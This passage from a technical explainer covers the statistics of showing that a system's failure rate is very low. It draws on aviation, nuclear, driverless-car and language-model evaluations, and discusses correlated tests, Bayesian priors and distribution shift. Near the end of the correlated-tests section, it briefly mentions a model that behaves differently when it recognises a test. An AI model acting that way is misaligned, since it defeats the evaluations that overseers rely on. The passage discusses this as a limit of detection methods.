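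| 1 | 47,000 | 66,000 | 4.7 million | 6.6 million |
| 2 | 63,000 | 84,000 | 6.3 million | 8.4 million |
| 10 | 170,000 | 201,000 | 17.0 million | 20.1 million |

The evaluator has to choose a row before testing. Someone who plans 3 million tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 4.7 million, hoping for no more failures, gives the system two chances to pass. A system whose true p is one in a million would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

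Under a plan that allows no failures, many good systems also fail the test. A system ten times safer than the one-in-a-million target still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million tests. A system must be about 58 times safer than the target to have a 95% chance of passing. If the plan allows two failures in 6.3 million tests, a system about eight times safer than the target has that same chance.

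Estimating a rare failure rate takes many more test runs than showing that it is below some bound. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number of runs needed for a language model that fails once in 100,000 queries. Estimating that rate with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million runs, whereas 300,000 runs without a failure would be enough to show that a failure rate is below one in 100,000. The precision of an estimate depends on how many failures the evaluator sees, and 10 million runs would produce about 100 of them, for a standard error of about 10% of the rate. Kim and colleagues then reduce the number of runs needed by sampling more heavily where failures concentrate.

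### Why general-purpose bounds are weak near zero

After 1,000 tests with no failures, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 3.9% on the failure rate, while the exact bound is 0.3%. Hoeffding's bound is much higher because the formula doesn't account for the low variance of rare failures. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the variance is less than an eightieth of a fair coin's. The chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests at that rate is 5%, but Hoeffding's formula shows only that it is at most 98%.

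The gap between Hoeffding's bound and the exact bound grows with the number of tests. Hoeffding's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many tests, while the exact bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. After a million clean tests, Hoeffding's bound is about 400 times the exact one. A sharper version of the inequality depends on p and gives exactly (1 − p)ⁿ for a clean record. The familiar version has a simpler formula but is less precise, slightly so when p is near one half and much more so when p is near zero.

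### What a prior adds

The classical bound describes how often the testing procedure errs. A Bayesian assessor instead treats p itself as uncertain (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). The assessor starts with a prior distribution, updates it on the test results, and reports the probability that p is below the bound.

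The usual prior for a failure probability is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). Each clean test multiplies the density by (1 − p), so after n of them the distribution is still a Beta, with b + n in place of b:

$$P(p \le x \mid n \text{ clean tests}) = \frac{\int_0^x p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b+n-1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b+n-1}\,dp}.$$

After n clean tests, the expected value of p falls from a/(a + b) to a/(a + b + n). With the uniform prior (a = b = 1), the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is what the classical method would give after one more clean test. For 1,000 tests, this is again 0.3%. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½), another common default, gives 0.19%, so the choice of prior makes a modest difference at this scale.

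When the claim is that p is below one in a million, the choice of prior matters far more than the tests do. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the claim is true is 0.1% under the uniform prior and 3.6% under the Jeffreys prior, although many assessors would call both priors uninformative. An assessor who starts with a beta prior with a = 1 and b = 3 million ends up 95% confident in the claim, but was already 95% confident before the first test. The 1,000 tests add only about 0.005 percentage points.

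The tests add so little because, by Kaur's measure of evidence, 1,000 clean results barely distinguish between values of p far below one in 1,000. The assessor's relative beliefs about those values therefore hardly change, although the results are strong evidence against values well above one in 1,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same thing for software that runs continuously, where the unknown is a failure rate per hour. Under a vague prior that gives every rate equal weight, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

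$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After running for any length of time without a failure, a system thus has only even odds of running that long again without one. Littlewood and Strigini then asked what someone must believe before testing to conclude, from 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has even odds of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the assessor must initially give the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and the thousand hours of testing raise that to 50%.

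### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with a real requirement that civil transport aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Even at that rate, they point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Under their vague prior, an assessor who wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a billion hours without failure must first see it run that long without failing.

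In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a laboratory would have to test a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once every 10¹⁰ hours, so one copy would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and they thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. Testing would have to run even longer to estimate the failure rate well, because a single failure gives little information about it.

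Engineers had hoped to do better with *reliability growth models*, which use the pattern of failures during debugging to predict how reliable a program will become. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from six programs. In one program, removing six bugs cut the failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. The estimates for the other five ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Debugging finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones, so each further gain takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

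Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the required testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight software handles ten or more inputs per second.

Language models are closer to the exception. Their failures are usually counted per request, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. At 100 tests per second, 3 million tests take a little over eight hours, so a bound of one in a million is practical for short requests. A bound of one in a billion would take almost a year at that speed. Long tasks are harder to test because each one takes more time. If an agent works for an hour on each task, 3 million tasks take more than 300 years of running time, or about four months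 with 1,000 copies running at once.

The developer also has to check every answer, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. If the grader misses half of all dangerous answers, 3 million tests in which it finds none support an upper bound no lower than two in a million on the rate of dangerous answers.

Standards bodies have handled the problem differently. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but another part of the standard acknowledges that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidance that sets no numerical target for software errors because no available method could show that a product meets one. British nuclear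 guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that 46,000 tests without a failure can support at 99% confidence.

### Driverless miles

Cars are a useful case because the harm is well defined and human drivers provide a benchmark. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

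Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% takes more driving, because it requires about 96 deaths and therefore 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are in fact 20% safer than human drivers, an 80% chance of demonstrating this requires about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the simple bound requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury, and showing a 20% improvement requires 161 million. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish the cars' safety through test driving alone before putting them on sale.

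Google's project later became the robotaxi company Waymo, which has now driven almost exactly the distance in the simplest calculation. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its safety data compare the cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The crash counts below follow from its published rates and percentages:

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers over the same miles | Waymo crashes |
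|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Death alone | not reported | not reported |

There are enough miles to settle the comparison for injury and airbag crashes, because with hundreds of crashes expected, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. There are also enough for serious injuries, even with only three events, because the 95% upper bound is about 7.8 expected events, less than a seventh of the benchmark. An independent study also found a lower rate for crashes in general. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

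Waymo has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, as the company itself says. It does not report fatal crashes separately but includes them in its "serious injury or worse" category, which leaves out cases where it could not obtain a police report. If none of the roughly three crashes in that category were fatal, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If all three were, it would be about 2.9. The human figure of 1.09 is only roughly comparable, because it counts deaths rather than crashes and includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand.

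A fleet much safer than human drivers could still miss Kalra and Paddock's target of 275 million miles without a death. If its true fatality rate were 80% below the human rate, it would have a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance. One death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

The software also changed while these miles were being driven. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because each release has too few on its own. The upper bound from the pooled record is valid for the average failure rate over the miles driven, as the bounds for unequal failure probabilities imply, but not for the version on the road today. If ten releases had each driven a tenth of the distance without a death, the upper bound for any one of them would be about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

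To apply the whole record to the newest release, someone has to argue that the update made nothing worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this argument has a serious gap for critical software, because a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it can be.

### Evidence from outside the test record

Safety engineers reply that testing is only one source of evidence. Waymo, for instance, uses a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, to decide whether to release a version, and later checks that process against the crash record. The company has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

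In Bayesian terms, such evidence justifies the prior. Littlewood and Strigini accept that very reliable complex software exists, such as American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. They doubt that anyone can know this about a new product before long use. A good record for the developer's methods doesn't help much. Starting from ignorance, ten successes in ten earlier projects give the next project an 11/12 chance of success, and so an 8% chance of falling short. Combining a prior that strong with failure-free tests improves on testing alone but can't support a claim near 10⁻⁹.

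Design analysis can help by splitting a rare failure into more common ones that tests can measure. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler advise engineers to build systems whose reliability does not depend on quantities that can't be measured accurately. Suppose an assistant proposes a dangerous action once in 10,000 tasks, and a separate filter misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If both figures hold, a dangerous action gets through once in 10 million tasks. Bounding that rate directly would take 30 million tests without a failure, while bounding the two parts separately takes about 30,000 and 3,000.

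The analysis would have to establish that the filter's miss rate applies to the dangerous actions this assistant proposes, not just to examples written for the test. Butler and Finelli show how much such an assumption can matter. In their example, a system takes the majority vote of three versions of a program, each of which fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in an hour of 3,600 runs. Without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%. A long test may not reveal the difference. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing has a 92% chance of never showing a joint failure.

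A proof can cover every input at once, which no number of tests can do. In *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) use only techniques that can be described completely in mathematics, and give up more powerful ones that engineers can analyse only by simulation and testing. Large neural networks can also be analysed only by simulation and testing, but developers can still prove properties of the ordinary software around them, for example that no payment goes out without a valid approval.

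Such a proof would have to show that the property rules out the harm and that the formal description matches the real system and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini consider the second requirement the deeper problem, since better tools can reduce errors in the proof. They suggest estimating the probability that the assumptions hold and treating the system as failed whenever they don't. If the assumptions have a one-in-1,000 chance of being false, this method cannot support a claim that the failure probability is below one in 1,000.

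Staged release turns early use into a larger test. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, along with regulation that changes as evidence comes in. If a popular assistant handles 2.5 billion messages a day, a release to 1% of its traffic would cover 3 million messages in only about three hours. The developer would have to show that it notices failures when they happen, that it can withdraw the system in time, and that the early users resemble the later ones.

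Each stage also has to be small compared with the exposure before it. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, doubling the total exposure after a failure-free record of any length carries a 50% chance of at least one failure. Keeping that chance to 5% means adding no more than about a nineteenth of the exposure so far. Because this method exposes real users to the failures it detects, it suits harms that people can recover from. If even one failure would be unacceptable, the evidence has to be gathered before release.

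## What do failure-free tests show when their outcomes are correlated?

If 1,000 independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.3%. When tests share causes, one pass makes another more likely, so the same result supports only a weaker bound. The size of the difference depends on the strength of the correlation, which cannot be estimated from these tests alone because their outcomes are all the same.

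### Where the correlation comes from

Tests made of rewordings, like those in the earlier examples, are common. Kaur points out that evaluators usually generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families.

The steps of an agent's run also influence each other. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how long language models can keep executing simple steps and found that errors already in a model's context make further errors more likely. Models did better when they could see only their most recent turns, but prompting them to check their own work did not fully remove the effect. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect occurs whatever the model's size but disappears in "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it answers. A hundred steps of one run may therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent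 tests, depending on how the developer runs the model. Kaur applies similar logic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, and counts an expert's hundred probes as one trial if each is adapted to the last reply.

Failures in conventional software can also be correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the *failure region*, the set of inputs on which a program fails. The inputs to a control system can follow a path that enters this region and stays there for a while, so failures come in bursts separated by long runs of passes. Failures can also cluster because the first one corrupts the program's internal state, or because conditions steadily worsen, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather.

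Using the same grader can correlate the outcomes of otherwise unrelated tests. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge each item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt on one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A grader that mistakes some kind of dangerous answer for a safe one will probably do so every time, so asking it again doesn't help. If that grader scores the whole evaluation, it will record every failure of that kind as a pass.

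### How many independent tests is a correlated set worth?

Survey statisticians account for correlation between samples with the *design effect*, the actual variance of an average divided by the variance it would have if the samples were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the design effect to Kish (1965).

Suppose n tests fall into groups of m, every outcome has variance σ², and any two outcomes in the same group have correlation ρ. A group's total then has a variance of mσ² from the individual outcomes plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. That is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance of m independent outcomes, so the effective sample size is

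$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If 1,000 tests consist of 50 templates with 20 variants each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5 and the tests are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. If none of them fails, the rule of three then gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3%, rather than the 0.3% it would give for 1,000 independent tests. Even if ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 tests are equivalent to only about 345 independent ones.

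Writing more variants of each template barely helps. A template can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent tests, however many variants it has. When ρ is 0.5, that limit is two, so the 50 templates can't be worth more than 100 independent tests. If the evaluator instead spread the 1,000 tests over 500 templates with two variants each, they would be worth about 667 independent tests.

This calculation is only approximate for a clean record, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Two sets of tests with the same ρ can have different chances of a clean record. Suppose most templates never fail and a few flawed ones fail on about half of their variants. Then ρ is about 0.5, and the correct bound for the 50 templates is about 3%, close to the shortcut's result. If each template instead has its own failure rate,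 drawn from a Beta distribution that also gives ρ = 0.5, the correct bound is about 1.7%. Kaur recommends this *beta-binomial* model over putting n_eff into the binomial formula, but adds that under both methods positive correlation always makes a clean record more likely.

### Correlations measured in language-model evaluations

In 2024, Miller recommended *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences, for evaluations whose questions come in groups:

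$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}.$$

Here n is the total number of questions, and D_c is the sum, over the questions in group c, of each score minus the overall average. The approximation is very close when there are many questions. If most scores in a group lie on the same side of the average, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, which raises the standard error. The formula therefore accounts for correlation within groups without a separate estimate of ρ.

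Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring each ratio gives the design effect.

Later evaluations found correlations of very different sizes. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, used the same 350 prompts for eight model variants and three guardrail settings. Its reported confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide, though its main results kept the same direction after the correction. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each rule. Once each rule was counted as a single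 observation, none of the four closest comparisons between leading models was statistically significant.

| Data | Outcomes | Grouped by | ρ | Worth in independent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (Miller) | 9,622 | 588 passages | not reported | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (Miller) | 2,500 | 250 questions | not reported | about 710 |
| RACE-H (Miller) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | not reported | about 2,900 |
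| *The Granularity Gap* | 8,830 | 350 prompts | 0.17 | about 1,716 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | about 5,200 | rules | 0.87 to 0.91 | 127 to 133 |

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested what happens to confidence intervals when an evaluator ignores the groups. Qiu ran a small open model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates and fills in different details. In repeated samples of 100 problems, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 99% of the time when every problem came from a different template, but only 51% of the time when the sample had ten variants from each of ten templates. Resampling whole templates, a common correction, raised the 51% to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates give little information about how much templates differ.

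Grouping mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. The correlation between outcomes within a repository was about 0.03, compared with 0.74 within a GSM-Symbolic template. Still, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) now computes clustered standard errors, but developers' safety reports rarely give readers enough information to compute them. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures and found none that described the dependence between outcomes. For example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports four flagged prompts out of 328. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those answers were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per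 answer, which is the rate users experience.

None of these corrections works with a failure-free record alone. If every test passes, every deviation from the average is zero, so Miller's clustered standard error is also zero. The evaluator has to get ρ from another source. Qiu estimated it from 15 questions that were not in the test. Widening the ordinary intervals to account for this estimate brought their coverage on the concentrated samples to between 93% and 98%.

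That worked for single attempts. When Qiu counted a problem as failed only if all 16 attempts failed, a rarer event, the estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to 0.61, and the widened intervals for ten templates contained the true score only 76% of the time. An evaluator who estimates ρ from common mistakes and applies it to rare dangerous ones takes a bigger risk, because rare failures may be much more concentrated on particular inputs than common ones are.

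### Failures that come in bursts

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but isn't sure. They use a model that Klotz published in 1973, which describes a sequence of tests with two numbers. One is the failure probability x, the same for every test. The other is the repeat probability λ, the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. (This λ has nothing to do with the expected number of failures in the Poisson approximation.)

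For the failure probability to stay at x throughout, a failure has to follow a pass with probability a = (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). A clean record of n tests needs a pass on the first test and then n − 1 tests without a switch from passing to failing, so its probability is

$$P(n \text{ passes}) = (1-x)(1-a)^{n-1}.$$

When λ equals x, a failure doesn't change the odds for the next test, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. Failures cluster when λ is larger than x and tend to alternate with passes when it is smaller.

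If a system fails on average once in 1,000 tests and is tested 10,000 times, the chance of seeing no failures is about 0.005% when outcomes are independent and about 37% when λ is 0.9. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but when λ is 0.9 they come in bursts that average ten failures each, so the tests contain about one burst on average and may well contain none. An evaluator who knew that λ was 0.9 could still get a valid upper bound on the failure rate from 10,000 tests without a failure, but it would be about 0.3%, compared with 0.03% for independent outcomes.

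When λ = 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the chance of seeing no failures is 1 − x however many tests the evaluator runs.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian assessor who uses the Klotz model needs a joint prior for x and λ, and hardly anyone could justify one in full. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give after testing.

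For example, suppose the tests are independent and an assessor is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000. The assessor has no other beliefs about it and wants to claim that it is at most one in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 75% exactly at one in 100,000, because that is where a good system is least likely to pass all the tests. It puts the other 25% just above one in 10,000, where an inadequate system is most likely to pass them. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the assessor can be at least 88% confident in the claim. After 50,000, the assessor can be at least 99.6% confident.

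Salako and Zhao extend the method to cases where the assessor doubts that the outcomes are independent. Their theorem requires a complete prior for x, but for λ it requires only the probability that the outcomes are positively correlated and the probability that they are negatively correlated. The assessor must also start out fairly confident in the claimed bound, though not so confident that testing is unnecessary.

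The theorem identifies the least favourable joint prior, which gives the lowest confidence in the bound of any prior that fits the stated beliefs. This prior assigns all the doubt about positive correlation to systems that violate the bound and have λ = 1, since those systems almost always produce a clean record. It assigns the doubt about negative correlation to systems that meet the bound and have λ = 0, which makes a clean record from them slightly less likely. All remaining probability goes to independent outcomes.

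Salako and Zhao use the example of a nuclear reactor protection system with a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. At the British power station Sizewell B, assessors used this target for a hardwired backup system, while the software-based primary system had a target of one in 1,000. The example has three assessors with different Beta priors. Each prior has a mean failure probability of one in 10,000, but the assessors' initial confidence that the system meets the target is 59%, 63% and 83%. Each assessor also gives a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation.

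The table applies the theorem's formula to these priors. The figures in brackets show the confidence of an assessor who assumes independence.

| Clean tests | Beta(2, 20000) | Beta(1, 10000) | Beta(0.1, 1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 63% | 83% |
| 20,000 | 76% (91%) | 83% (95%) | 93% (99.5%) |
| 100,000 | 36% (over 99.9%) | 65% (over 99.9%) | 93% (over 99.9%) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% (over 99.9%) | 17% (over 99.9%) | 91% (over 99.9%) |

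With 5% doubts, none of the three assessors ever reaches 99% confidence. Their confidence peaks after a few tens of thousands of tests and then falls. Salako and Zhao prove that it eventually falls to zero if the assessor gives positive correlation any nonzero probability.

### Why more clean tests can reduce confidence

The early tests raise confidence because they rule out bad systems whose failures are independent. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has almost no chance of passing 20,000 independent tests. But the tests can't rule out a system that violates the target and has λ = 1, because it passes any number of tests with probability up to 99.99%.

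As testing goes on, good independent systems become less likely to pass every test, compared with perfectly correlated ones. A system that fails independently once in a million demands has a 90% chance of passing 100,000 tests, but only a 0.005% chance of passing ten million. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's belief therefore shifts first from bad independent systems to good ones, and later from good independent systems to perfectly correlated ones.

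How fast confidence falls depends on how much prior probability is on failure rates very close to zero, since only extremely reliable systems remain plausible after so many passes. The Beta(0.1, 1000) prior has much more probability there than the other two, and with it the assessor would still be about 83% confident after a billion tests without a failure. Doubts about negative correlation make almost no difference, because a long run of passes is evidence against outcomes that alternate.

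Confidence falls to zero as failure-free tests accumulate only if the assessor leaves perfect correlation possible. If the assessor with the Beta(1, 10000) prior could rule out every λ above 0.99, confidence would drop to about 37% near a million tests but recover to over 99% by ten million. An unreliable system would then eventually fail even if its outcomes were strongly correlated, so a long enough run without failures would be evidence of reliability.

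The fall also depends on assuming that the system has at least some faults. Salako and Zhao expected the conservative result to be much closer to the independent one if the assessor gave some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Their companion paper confirms that confidence no longer falls in this case. A fault-free system passes every test, just as a perfectly correlated one does, so further passes can't favour either explanation. If θ is the prior probability that the system is fault-free, φ₂ the prior probability of positive correlation and b the target, confidence levels off at

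$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-b)\varphi_2}.$$

An assessor who starts with a 70% probability that the system is fault-free and a 5% probability that test outcomes are positively correlated ends up 93% confident. To reach 99% by testing, the assessor would have to start with a probability of positive correlation below about 0.7%. The companion paper accepts the idea of a fault-free system for simple reactor protection software but rejects it for driverless cars, because their software relies on imperfect machine learning. Language models rely on it too, so the same objection applies to them.

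In the Klotz model, λ = 1 means that test outcomes are perfectly correlated, so a system that passes once will pass forever. After enough failure-free tests, an assessor with the least favourable prior is therefore nearly certain both that x is above one in 10,000 and that the next test will pass. If the software's outcomes were also perfectly correlated in use, the high x would be no cause for concern. But Salako and Zhao have other explanations in mind, such as tests that are unrepresentatively easy or a checker that misses failures. Neither would protect users, who will meet the hard inputs and suffer the failures that the checker missed.

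The assessor therefore has to decide which claim the tests are meant to support. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a claim. The least favourable prior for a bound on x differs from the one for predicting that the next thousand uses will pass. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that using one in place of the other produces unjustified optimism.

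### How much the independence assumption matters

In the companion paper, the effect of possible correlation ranges from negligible to severe. Its examples use 100,000 failure-free tests and a 99% confidence bound on the probability of failure. If the system might be fault-free and the assessor has no doubt that the tests are independent, the bound is 3.7 in 100,000, and small doubts raise it only gradually. If the assessor will claim only that the system probably fails at most once in 100,000 demands, the bound without doubts is similar, at 4.7 in 100,000, but a 0.35% prior probability of positive correlation raises it to one in ten, about 2,000 times higher.

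The jump is so large because 99% confidence leaves only 1% for all other explanations combined. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, while a bad system whose outcomes are perfectly correlated is almost certain to pass them all. A doubt about independence of a few tenths of a percent is therefore enough to account for the whole 1%.

A few failures can help, because a sequence that contains both failures and passes can't have λ = 1. A long run of passes after an isolated failure can therefore eventually bring confidence close to certainty. Salako and Zhao show this for a fleet of driverless cars, with a target of one fatal event per 100 million miles. Every additional failure greatly increases the distance the cars have to drive to reach that confidence, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the assessor is initially at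 least as confident that outcomes are positively correlated as that the system is very reliable, a few isolated failures leave the conservative confidence at zero, however long the cars drive afterwards.

The Klotz model also describes many evaluations poorly. It links each outcome only to the one before it and keeps λ constant, so it can't represent a software update or a fault that reappears every winter. It also doesn't fit tests built from templates, where outcomes are related within a template but not across templates. If an evaluator draws 50 templates independently, there are still 50 independent results even when outcomes within each template are perfectly correlated, and observing no failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. Drawing more templates lowers that bound, whatever ρ is.

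Independent templates don't help if the same grader misses the failures in all of them. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, which means running the whole procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and counting how often the procedure detects it. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models, but almost none report the detection rate. A high rate would be direct evidence that the procedure can detect the capability, though it could still miss it in a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

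## What happens when deployment differs from the test?

An upper confidence bound applies to the failure probability on the test distribution. If inputs in deployment follow a different distribution, the bound can be far too low, even when the tests are independent and the grader is perfect. A small shift in the inputs barely changes average accuracy, but it can make a rare failure thousands of times more common.

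### Why rare failures are so sensitive

The *total variation distance* d between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. If the system's chance of failing on any given input stays the same, then

$$p_{\text{use}} \le p_{\text{test}} + d,$$

where the two failure probabilities refer to the deployment distribution and the test distribution. Suppose d is 0.001. A model that answers 90% of test questions correctly will answer between 89.9% and 90.1% correctly in use, and nobody would notice. A model that fails once in a million tests could fail about 1,000 times in a million uses.

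Suppose an assistant fails half the time on one unusual kind of input and never fails on anything else. If that kind makes up one in 10 million tests, the failure probability p is 5 × 10⁻⁸. If it makes up one in 1,000 requests in deployment, p is 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 10,000 times higher. The other 99.9% of requests look just like the tests, and overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. But over a billion requests, expected failures rise from 50 to 500,000.

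A million tests of this assistant would have a 95% chance of finding no failures, and the evaluator would then report an upper bound of three in a million. That bound is correct for the test distribution, but the failure probability in deployment is about 170 times higher.

Measuring d doesn't get around the problem. To support a claim of one in a million, d has to be below one in a million. Even if someone knew which inputs were dangerous, showing that they are this rare would take about 3 million requests from actual use with no dangerous input among them, by the rule of three. An evaluator with that many real requests could test the system on them directly instead of measuring d.

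### The likelihood-ratio bound

A more informative bound compares the two distributions input by input. Let f(x) be the chance of failure on input x, and let w(x) be the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of x in use divided by its probability in the tests. Then

$$p_{\text{use}} = \sum_x P_{\text{test}}(x)\,w(x)\,f(x) \le W\,p_{\text{test}},$$

where W is the largest value of w. If no input is more than twice as common in use as in the tests, p can at most double, however rare the failure is. In the example W is 10,000, and p rises by exactly that factor. After n clean tests, the 95% bound for use is about 3W/n, so a claim of one in a million would take 30 billion clean tests.

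Dividing both sides of the equation by the failure probability in testing shows that p changes from testing to deployment by a factor equal to the average of w over the test failures. It therefore hardly matters how similar the distributions look on inputs the system handles well. If testing produced no failures, the evaluator has no failures over which to average w.

Evaluators sometimes correct for a known shift by giving each test a weight of w(x), which reduces the effective sample size to

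$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

Over the whole test distribution in the example, this makes a million tests equivalent to about 91,000. But 90% of samples of a million tests contain no unusual inputs. Because the inputs that matter are missing, every weight in such a sample is the same, and the formula returns the full million, as if the sample were ideal. Even a bound based on 91,000 clean tests would be too low by a factor of about 15.

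The correction also requires knowing w. To estimate w for some kind of input, the evaluator needs examples of that kind, but there are none from use before release, and a few early requests don't help much. Suppose an unusual kind of input makes up about one in 10 million test inputs, and the evaluator has a million tests and 100 real requests. The chance that none of them is of this kind is 90% if the kind is equally rare in use and 82% if it is 10,000 times more common in use, so finding none barely helps the evaluator distinguish a ratio of 1 from a ratio of 10,000.

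A statistical model can still output a ratio for inputs that nobody has sampled, but that number comes from the model's assumptions. If a kind of input can't occur in the tests, w is infinite and the bound sets no limit. An evaluator can assume a maximum shift and compute the worst case within it, but the tests can't provide that maximum.

Both bounds also require the "input" to include everything that affects the answer, such as the developer's hidden instructions, the tools and the files an agent can reach. If a search tool works in the test but times out in deployment, the same message can have a different chance of failure, and comparing the messages alone won't reveal this change.

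### Why the distribution changes

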